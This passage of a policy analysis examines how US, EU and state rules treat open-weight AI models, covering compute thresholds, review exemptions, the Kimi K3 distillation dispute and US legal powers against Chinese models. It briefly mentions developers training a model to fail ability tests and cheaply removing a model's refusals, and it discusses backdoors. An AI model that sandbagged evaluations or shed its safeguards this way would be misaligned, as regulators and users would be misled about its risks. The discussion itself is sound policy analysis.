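Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he opposes banning American companies from using Chinese models, partly because a ban would not stop criminals, and notes that it would protect US AI companies from competition. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's main open-weight competitors,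 though he defends them on security grounds.

Sacks predicts that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though large chains find food safety rules easier to follow. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a model. AI also has a handful of leading developers, so losing two or three would harm competition much more than losing a few restaurants.

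### The dispute of August 2026

The White House framework of August 2026 applied the 30-day review only to closed models, contrary to the moat argument that security rules will burden open-weight developers most.

Within a day, *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (Park, 2026), a machine-written commentary on the news site Forkast, argued that the exemption gave open-weight developers a structural advantage because they could release models while closed developers had to wait. It overstated the case by describing the voluntary review as mandatory.

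The delay could be expensive. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. If a new model would raise that by 10%, holding it back for 30 days would cost the company about $530 million, far more than the review itself. It would also shorten the company's lead. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's general index when Moonshot published its weights, so a 30-day wait would have used up almost a third of that lead if Moonshot had still released on schedule. But if Moonshot depended on distilling closed models, its release might have been delayed too, because it couldn't start collecting a model's answers until the model was available.

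The exemption also rewards the riskier choice. A developer that is unsure whether to publish its weights can avoid the review by publishing them, even though it can never take them back.

Ending the exemption for open-weight models would not have helped closed developers much, because their closest open-weight competitors were Chinese and unlikely to volunteer for review. It would mainly have slowed American open-weight developers, such as Thinking Machines, relative to Chinese competitors such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Shortening the review would have helped more. With a ten-day first phase for both open-weight and closed models, most developers would have lost about a tenth of a 95-day lead.

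Xinhua also reported that an exempt model might still face review if its abilities later improved sharply. An American open-weight developer therefore can't be sure that its next model will be exempt, and it can't look up the rules it might have to meet. The organisations that asked for the framework's release, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that this secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, as Stan reports. Publishing the framework would cost the government almost nothing and would give small developers the same chance to prepare as the largest ones.

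### Reducing the harm to competition

The government can remove most of the fixed cost by paying for the tests. At $2 million each, 30 reviews a year would cost $60 million. That is six times CAISI's current budget, but less than the nearly $100 million that Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. If Congress won't pay, the reviewer could charge fees that rise with a developer's revenue. Developers would still bear some costs, such as preparing documents. A standard form and early advice would keep these costs down for first-time filers.

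A fixed deadline limits delay only if it covers the whole process. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that companies in the EU wait a median of about 19 to 22 months for a medical device certificate. Much of that time is spent on preliminary checks and issuing the certificate rather than on technical assessment. From January 2028, the private bodies that certify devices will have to publish their median time from application to certificate. A body that reviews AI models could do the same, with separate figures for small and large developers, so that anyone could see whether one group waited longer.

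Shared results would save developers from paying for the same test twice. If the United States, Britain and the EU accepted one another's results, a small company could enter all three markets after one set of tests. A company that fine-tuned a reviewed model could rely on the original results and test only what it had changed. Publishing the results would also help with the problem that appeared under the GDPR, because a cautious customer who might otherwise choose a famous developer could check that a little-known one had passed.

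A security agency could show its draft rules to the competition authority before adopting them. In a 2021 joint statement noted by Johnson and colleagues, Britain's competition and privacy regulators acknowledged that their aims can conflict in digital markets and promised to cooperate more. For an AI rule, the competition authority could estimate how many developers would stop publishing weights and whether those that remained could raise prices. The competition authority should have a short deadline and no veto, since it can't judge how dangerous a model is. But if it found that a cheaper duty would give the same protection, the security agency should have to explain publicly why it chose the more expensive one.

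## Which models a rule should cover

A review costs developers less if it covers few models, but it has to cover the ones that pose security risks. No agency could test every model, since Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A law therefore needs a trigger, a fact about the model or its developer that decides whether the law applies.

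### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | What it measures | When it is known | How developers avoid it | Whom it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Effort put into training | Before training starts | Distil a larger model | Developers of large but mediocre models |
| Tested ability | What the model can do in the tested fields | When the model is nearly finished | Test it badly, or train it to fail | Developers whose models add nothing to what is already public |
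| Revenue or spending | The developer's means | Revenue after the financial year, spending during training | Move the work to a separate company | Rich organisations with harmless models |
| Number of users | Reach | Months after release | Distribute copies that nobody counts | Developers of popular, harmless models |
| Openness | Whether the developer can undo the release | When the developer decides to publish | Offer the model only as a service | Students, hobbyists and most researchers |

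Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of weights used for each token times the number of training tokens. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, so its training would have passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens.

A developer can also count processors and time. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for about two months. If each one performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent Nvidia chips, the total was:

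4,000 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On this estimate, Large 4's training compute is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the 10²⁶ operations set as the threshold in California and New York. Large 4, one of the three leading open-weight models of late 2026, may therefore fall outside both state laws.

Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, share much of their training compute, but GLM-5.3 is far better at writing exploits. A test of ability would show this difference, but a developer can't run it until the model is nearly finished, and may run it badly.

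A revenue threshold protects small companies, but a criminal can do as much damage with a small company's model as with a large one's. A start-up with generous investors can also train a powerful model before it has much revenue. A spending threshold tracks compute more closely, but it weakens over time because the same money buys more computation as chips improve.

The number of users is a sensible threshold for rules on harms that grow with use, such as political bias or a backdoor. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, sets stricter duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are a poor threshold for rules on misuse, because one skilled criminal can cause serious harm. Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model either, since a single download might serve an entire bank.

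### Three difficult cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens written by a frontier model. By the rule of thumb, this distillation takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 4% of the EU's threshold, even if training the frontier model took 10²⁶ FLOP. A law could add the frontier model's compute to the total, but it would also cover many harmless translation and summarising tools. Revenue and user numbers depend on who trained the model and don't show what it learned. Only an ability test can distinguish a distilled hacking model from a distilled translator. Missing the hacking model would be serious, because a compressed model of this size can run on a good gaming computer.

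The second case is a start-up that fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro to answer customers' questions. If Moonshot's compute counts towards the start-up's total, the start-up could take on a frontier developer's duties by spending a few thousand dollars. If only the start-up's own compute counts, the start-up is exempt, but so is a group that spends the same amount on removing the model's refusals. A rule based only on what a model can do would cover the start-up too, because its model inherits Kimi's hacking skills. A better test is whether the modified model can do anything dangerous that the public original can't. Training on customer-service records is unlikely to add such an ability, but training on exploits might.

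Finally, suppose a university trains a model on DNA sequences with 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights for other biologists. The model has few users and earns nothing, but it might help someone design a more dangerous virus. The tests that CAISI and OpenAI use on language models wouldn't work on it, because it can't process written questions. A revenue limit would be arbitrary, since a large university with a hospital can take in more than $500 million a year and a small one with the same model would not. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences if they used more than 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. The lower threshold would have covered the university's model but also many harmless ones, so exceeding it would be a better reason to run a specialist test than to delay publication.

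### How the EU AI Act classifies open models

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for "general-purpose" AI models and a stricter set for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

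Providers of general-purpose models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Developers who release a model as free and open-source do not have to keep documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

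To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions, but not a ban on commercial use or a fee that begins above a certain scale. Mistral Large 4 and Ergo would probably not qualify, because their licences require large hosting companies to have a separate agreement with the developer. That requirement doesn't improve security, so the exemption rewards developers for opening the market to competitors, not for making a safer release.

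Even a fully open model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission could use this power to cover a dangerous distilled model, but only after someone had noticed it.

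A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run. This can give officials months of warning, much more than the 30 days' access in the White House framework. The estimate may be off by 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

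The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but it must prove this and meet the stricter duties until the Commission agrees. It can't avoid the classification by relying on safeguards, and this rule suits open-weight models.

The definition of systemic risk suits open-weight models less well. It covers abilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the European Commission says this level will rise as models improve. But a model that can break into a bank's computers doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so their developers could argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced. A threshold set at a fixed level of dangerous ability would remove that argument.

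### Duties for models with systemic risk

The developer of a model with systemic risk has four additional duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft or attack.

These duties are harder to apply once the weights are public. Protecting the weights from theft serves a purpose only before publication, and a developer can't report misuse that it never hears about. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which offers developers a standard way to comply, acknowledges this difficulty. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users. Amazon and Mistral have both signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much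 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Under the Act, a developer that has notified the Commission and done its own testing can release the weights without waiting for officials to examine or approve the model.

### Who is responsible after a modification

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, but the guidelines treat a company as the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. When the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

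The start-up with the customer-service model would be far below this limit. If it crossed the limit, it would have to document only its modification, but it would also take on the stricter duties if the original model had systemic risk.

The European Commission chose one-third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. But removing a model's refusals takes far less compute and can make the model more dangerous than many larger modifications do. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the limit partly on the grounds that the original developer can't foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is a good reason for it to test a version without refusals before release.

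Further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it takes. GLM-5.3 would therefore probably count as a later stage of GLM-5.2, and Z.ai would have to update its risk assessment instead of relying on tests of the weaker version.

When a developer distills a model, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model but count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data the developer later discards. If the frontier model in the example above used 100 billion weights for each token, generating 2 trillion tokens would add about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would be less than a tenth of 10²⁵. The small model would count as general-purpose, but the stricter duties would not apply unless the Commission designated it.

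The university's model would probably not count as general-purpose. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, and give the example of a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. They contain no similar example for biology, but a model that reads and writes only DNA looks equally narrow. A rule written for general-purpose models can therefore miss a more dangerous specialised model.

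A company may take on a model provider's duties without modifying the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, and a company builds the model into a product and sells the product there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm should check a free model's licence for such an exclusion before building on it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

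The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before the duties applied have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce its risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw or recall the model, though this would achieve little once the weights are public.

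The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those discussions aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

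The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow them up. When enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The office does have outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Whistleblowers might know about an unreported model before officials do.

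The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They also left the 10²⁵ threshold and the open-source exemption unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The amendments do more for companies that build products on open models. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they also extended simpler documentation and adjusted limits on fines, previously available only to small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model. Mistral would therefore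 answer to the AI Office for its own assistant, while a start-up selling a similar product based on Mistral's model would usually answer to a national authority.

The threshold remains in dispute. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and the Commission hadn't committed to a change. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Raising it to 10²⁶ would spare the AI Office work on many ordinary models, but on the estimate above, it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Mistral Large 4.

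### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower than the EU's law. Both apply to developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
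|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Role of revenue | Some relief for smaller companies | More duties above $500 million | More duties above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

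The details of the state laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares them with a federal draft that would exempt developers earning less than $50 million. None of the three difficult cases would reach 10²⁶ FLOP if only its own compute were counted.

The state laws also define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause the required amount of harm in a single incident. This definition fits a large attack on a power grid better than the likely misuse of an open-weight model, in which hundreds of criminals might each use their own copy to rob a few companies. The total damage could be very large without any single attack meeting the definition.

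An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm before release. Open-source developers feared that they would be liable for what other people did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. The distilled model and the university's biology model both support his objection, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness.

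### Whether openness should change the rule

The EU exempts open models until they become dangerous enough. The state laws make no such distinction, and the White House framework excludes open-weight models however capable they are. These choices reflect three different views of how a rule should treat openness.

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed the same testing requirement for open and closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasons roughly as follows:

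1. A sufficiently capable model could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, whether it is open or closed.
2. Open weights may increase this risk, because developers can't easily control or withdraw them, but new methods may also reduce it.
3. Tests before release are the best way to find out how dangerous a particular model is.
4. Governments should therefore require such tests for all sufficiently capable models, and shouldn't ban open weights as a category.

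Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he rejects the assumption in the industry's open letter that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where defence may be much slower than attack.

The proposal's main weakness is that Anthropic doesn't say what would happen to a model that failed testing. It also doesn't define "sufficiently capable". If passing required safeguards that users can't remove, the rule would in practice ban the most capable open-weight models, although Amodei opposes a ban. He accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is at risk from them too. Agreement on hacking looks less likely because governments use cyberattacks themselves.

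Supporters of an exemption start from the benefits of openness. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the Act's recognition that open source helps research, innovation and economic growth. The argument in the Act itself is:

1. Open models support research and create opportunities for other companies.
2. Developers who publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use have already given outsiders much of the information that regulators want.
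3. Making them prepare separate documents would therefore add costs and little transparency.
4. They should be exempt from that requirement.

This is a good argument for less paperwork, but it doesn't support an exemption from security testing. Anyone can inspect the weights of GLM-5.3, but that doesn't stop a criminal from using them. Publishing the weights also doesn't show a regulator how the model would perform after specialised training. The EU is therefore right to end the exemption for dangerous models, though it relies too heavily on compute to identify them.

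Özcan and colleagues would go further and treat open releases more strictly than closed ones. Their case can be put this way:

1. A developer can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards.
2. People may discover a dangerous ability only after release.
3. A mistaken release therefore does more lasting harm if the weights are public.
4. Developers should publish the weights of advanced models only when credible evidence shows that they can control the risks.

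The premises are sound, but the conclusion requires evidence that worst-case tests can't yet provide. A strict reviewer could therefore reject every capable open-weight model, even one that added almost no risk because people had already downloaded a better one. Özcan and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing several levels of access based on risk, so a developer who couldn't justify full publication might still share the weights with vetted researchers.

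Openness is a poor trigger for review. It matters later, when the reviewer decides how far to rely on a model's safeguards and how much uncertainty to accept. An open-weight model no more capable than those already public needs only a short comparison with them, whatever its compute or licence.

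## Restrictions by country of origin

A government can also restrict models according to where their developers are based. American officials can't make a company in Beijing submit its weights for testing, so some instead want to limit how Americans use Chinese models. On July 8, 2026, Cooper, in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (2026), relayed a report that the government wanted to curb the use of these models by companies trying to cut costs. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 eight days later.

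### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 to build K3. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that he wrote on X that the company had developed a special platform to distill US models on a large scale. He also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

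Chow notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be "Guinness World Record stuff" (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

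Xian's timeline is weaker than it looks because Fable was available before its return on July 1. It already had customers on June 12, when the Commerce Department's export directive led Anthropic to switch it off. A developer can also add another model's answers late in training, which takes much less time than training from scratch. The dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed to most of K3's training, but they don't rule out a smaller contribution near the end.

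According to Shen, other critics argued on X that distillation isn't theft because nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. That may defeat a copyright claim, but a company that opens accounts under false names still breaks its contract with the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee later cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had done this. Those findings make the general accusation more credible, but they don't establish what K3 was trained on.

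China's government rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3 and, in November, those of K3.1 Pro.

The State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies on October 19 in a different case, and Moonshot was not among them. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had founded one of the five, and a jury had convicted him of stealing Google's trade secrets. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press story, names the start-up programme MiraclePlus as another target and says the other three were linked to it.

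A new Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 may affect Moonshot more. It requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

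### The House report of November 20

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began a joint investigation in April 2026. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents and briefings. The companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, as Smalley reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

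Airbnb is the best-documented case. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

These cases show that large companies rely on Chinese models for everyday work. They don't show how common the practice is, since the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive", or that a model harmed anyone. Airbnb's arrangement avoids one of the main dangers, because customer conversations don't have to go to a server in China.

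The chairmen see the low price as part of a plan to make foreign companies dependent. They point out that Chinese developers lose a lot of money and survive with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, and that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms. The losses and state support are better evidence of such a plan than the licence terms, because Amazon and Mistral, which are not Chinese, put similar terms in their licences.

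The investigators also found procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. People linked to a military cyber unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu (Z.ai), most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The visits are a reason to worry that Zhipu might cooperate with the army, but they are not evidence that it has altered a published model.

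The chairmen propose to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and critical infrastructure. They also want a standard that would let buyers find out which model a product uses. Their other recommendations include sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and building American alternatives.

Congress was already working on the last of these. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote adoption of US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have also urged President Trump to support low-cost American models. Informing users better and offering them a good substitute could reduce the use of Chinese models without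 a ban.

### What the existing legal powers can reach

Most of the relevant US laws control either government purchases or exports, and few were written to stop Americans from downloading free model weights.

| Legal tool | What officials can do with it | Could it stop a private company from running downloaded Chinese weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement order | Remove a supplier's products from government systems | Only in government work |
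| Entity List | Require licences for exports to a named company | No |
| Other export controls | Restrict chips, closed weights or computing for foreign users | No |
| Commerce Department's technology-services rules | Prohibit transactions in technology from a foreign adversary | Possibly, but no court has decided |
| Emergency economic powers | Freeze a company's assets and ban dealings with it | Doubtful for finished, published weights |
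| New act of Congress | Ban distribution or use directly | Yes, if it survives a free-speech challenge |

**Procurement.** A 2018 law created a council of federal agencies to identify risky suppliers. On the council's recommendation, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can exclude a supplier from civilian agencies. The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence can do the same in their own fields (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

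DHS used this power against DeepSeek in an order dated July 24, 2026, and published on October 20. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, but they can ask for exceptions. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

That phrase could be hard to apply. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own model R1, so their original weights are American and some of their later training is Chinese. An agency would also have to decide whether the order covers an accounting program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Udinmwen (2026) calls third-party products a major tracking challenge in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*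 and notes that private use remains legal.

The order also names only one developer, DeepSeek, so an agency could switch to Kimi. A bipartisan bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would close this gap by covering developers linked to China and other foreign adversaries. Agencies would need approval to use these developers' models, according to MeriTalk.

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may export certain American goods and technology without a licence. The department added Zhipu in January 2025. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3 about 19 months later, Americans could still download it legally, because the list only restricts what a company can obtain from the United States.

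**Other export controls.** In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US export control on model weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open weights, partly because US export law generally doesn't cover information that is already public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open model, since anyone could already download that model.

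The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would not have kept Chinese models out of the United States even if it had been enforced, because it restricted exports, and downloading a model from China is an import.

Export controls work better before a model exists. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is access to chips, because a Chinese developer may need American chips to train a model, even though it can publish the weights without American help.

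A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if the risk is too great. In 2024 the department used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from updating copies they already had. The ban didn't penalise people who kept using the software.

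A similar ban could stop American cloud companies from selling access to Kimi, and perhaps make Hugging Face delete the files. The department's definition of a transaction includes "use", so in theory it could also pursue companies like Airbnb. But a downloaded model, unlike Kaspersky's software, doesn't depend on a steady supply of updates.

**Emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for Treasury sanctions, lets the president freeze a foreign company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from paying for its hosted service or investing in it, and would probably deter large companies from using its models at all.

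Restrictions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) might not cover free downloads of foreign models, because the act bars the president from using it to block imports of "information or informational materials". Congress listed films, tapes, CD-ROMs and similar items as examples. In 2020, two federal courts relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok under IEEPA.

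It is unclear whether the exemption covers weights. Like a film, they are a finished file that anyone can copy, and the Treasury's regulations generally require exempt material to exist in full before the transaction. A hosted service that writes new answers on request would have trouble meeting that requirement. But unlike a film, weights can perform tasks when run, and a court might treat them as software. The Commerce Department's technology-services rules rest on the same act, so the exemption could apply to them too.

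### The free-speech objection

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, but not the First Amendment. Opponents of a ban could argue that:

1. The Constitution protects Americans' right to receive information from abroad, including foreign propaganda, as the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965).
2. It also protects computer source code, as a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).
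3. Published weights are information too, and researchers study and discuss them.
4. The government therefore needs a strong justification for stopping people from sharing them.

The third premise is the doubtful one. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion unlabelled numbers and learn an idea from them, as a programmer can with source code. People value weights mainly for what a computer does with them.

Even if a court accepted all four steps, the government might win. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market, mainly because the app could give China data on millions of Americans. This reasoning applies well to Moonshot's hosted service but poorly to a copy of Kimi on an American server, which sends no data to Moonshot.

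Whether a ban survived in court would depend heavily on the government's stated reason. A ban meant to prevent backdoors would be easier to defend than one meant to keep out Communist Party talking points, because courts are most hostile to laws that suppress a point of view. Officials would therefore have a better chance if they relied on the security evidence and left out the political bias that CAISI measured.

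### Whether a ban would make Americans safer

The case for a general ban, assembled from the House chairmen's warnings, runs roughly as follows:

1. Beijing has power over Chinese developers and could make them plant defects or withhold future versions.
2. American companies can't reliably find a planted defect, or even tell which of their products contain a Chinese model.
3. Removing the models will become more expensive as more products depend on them, as happened with Huawei's equipment.
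4. Chinese releases also give criminals dangerous abilities and help China to compete with the United States.
5. The government should therefore ban the models now.

The chairmen ask for less than this. Their concern about delay is reasonable. They also cite the Chinese company DJI, whose drones police forces, farmers and power companies had adopted long before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. But the first three premises concern defects and dependence, and the fourth adds two other dangers that a ban would do little to reduce.

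Attackers who are willing to rob a bank will also be willing to download a banned model, and a US law can't delete the copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that are already abroad. A ban could stop American cloud companies from renting out processors to run these models, so an attacker would have to hide the model's identity or find a foreign host. That would hardly have affected the attacker in the South Korean bank case, who was probably a Chinese speaker using a reseller.

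A country-of-origin ban would restrict defenders more than attackers, because defenders usually obey the law. Under such a ban, Hugging Face would have had to investigate its July break-in without GLM-5.2, the model it used.

**Hidden defects.** A ban would work better against hidden defects, because the people it protects are the ones who would comply. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with an American model, a backdoor in Qwen could no longer affect its customers. The ban would provide less protection if a supplier had renamed a Chinese model or distilled it into another one. American models also have defects, and a company that switched to a badly tested one might become less secure.

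Banning Americans from using Chinese models would do little to slow Chinese research. Moonshot and Alibaba would lose some publicity, user feedback and future customers, but not much revenue, because companies can use their open models without paying them. The Chinese military would still have access to the models.

Controls on chips and distillation appear to have more effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said that American developers' safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay, and that the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Anonymous sources at a delayed company may prefer to blame the US government for the delay. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 on November 23, and says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

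If Moonshot's releases did become less frequent, its models would be older on average. Suppose each new model arrives three months behind the best closed one. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With a release every twelve months, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine:

(3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6 months

(3 + 15) ÷ 2 = 9 months

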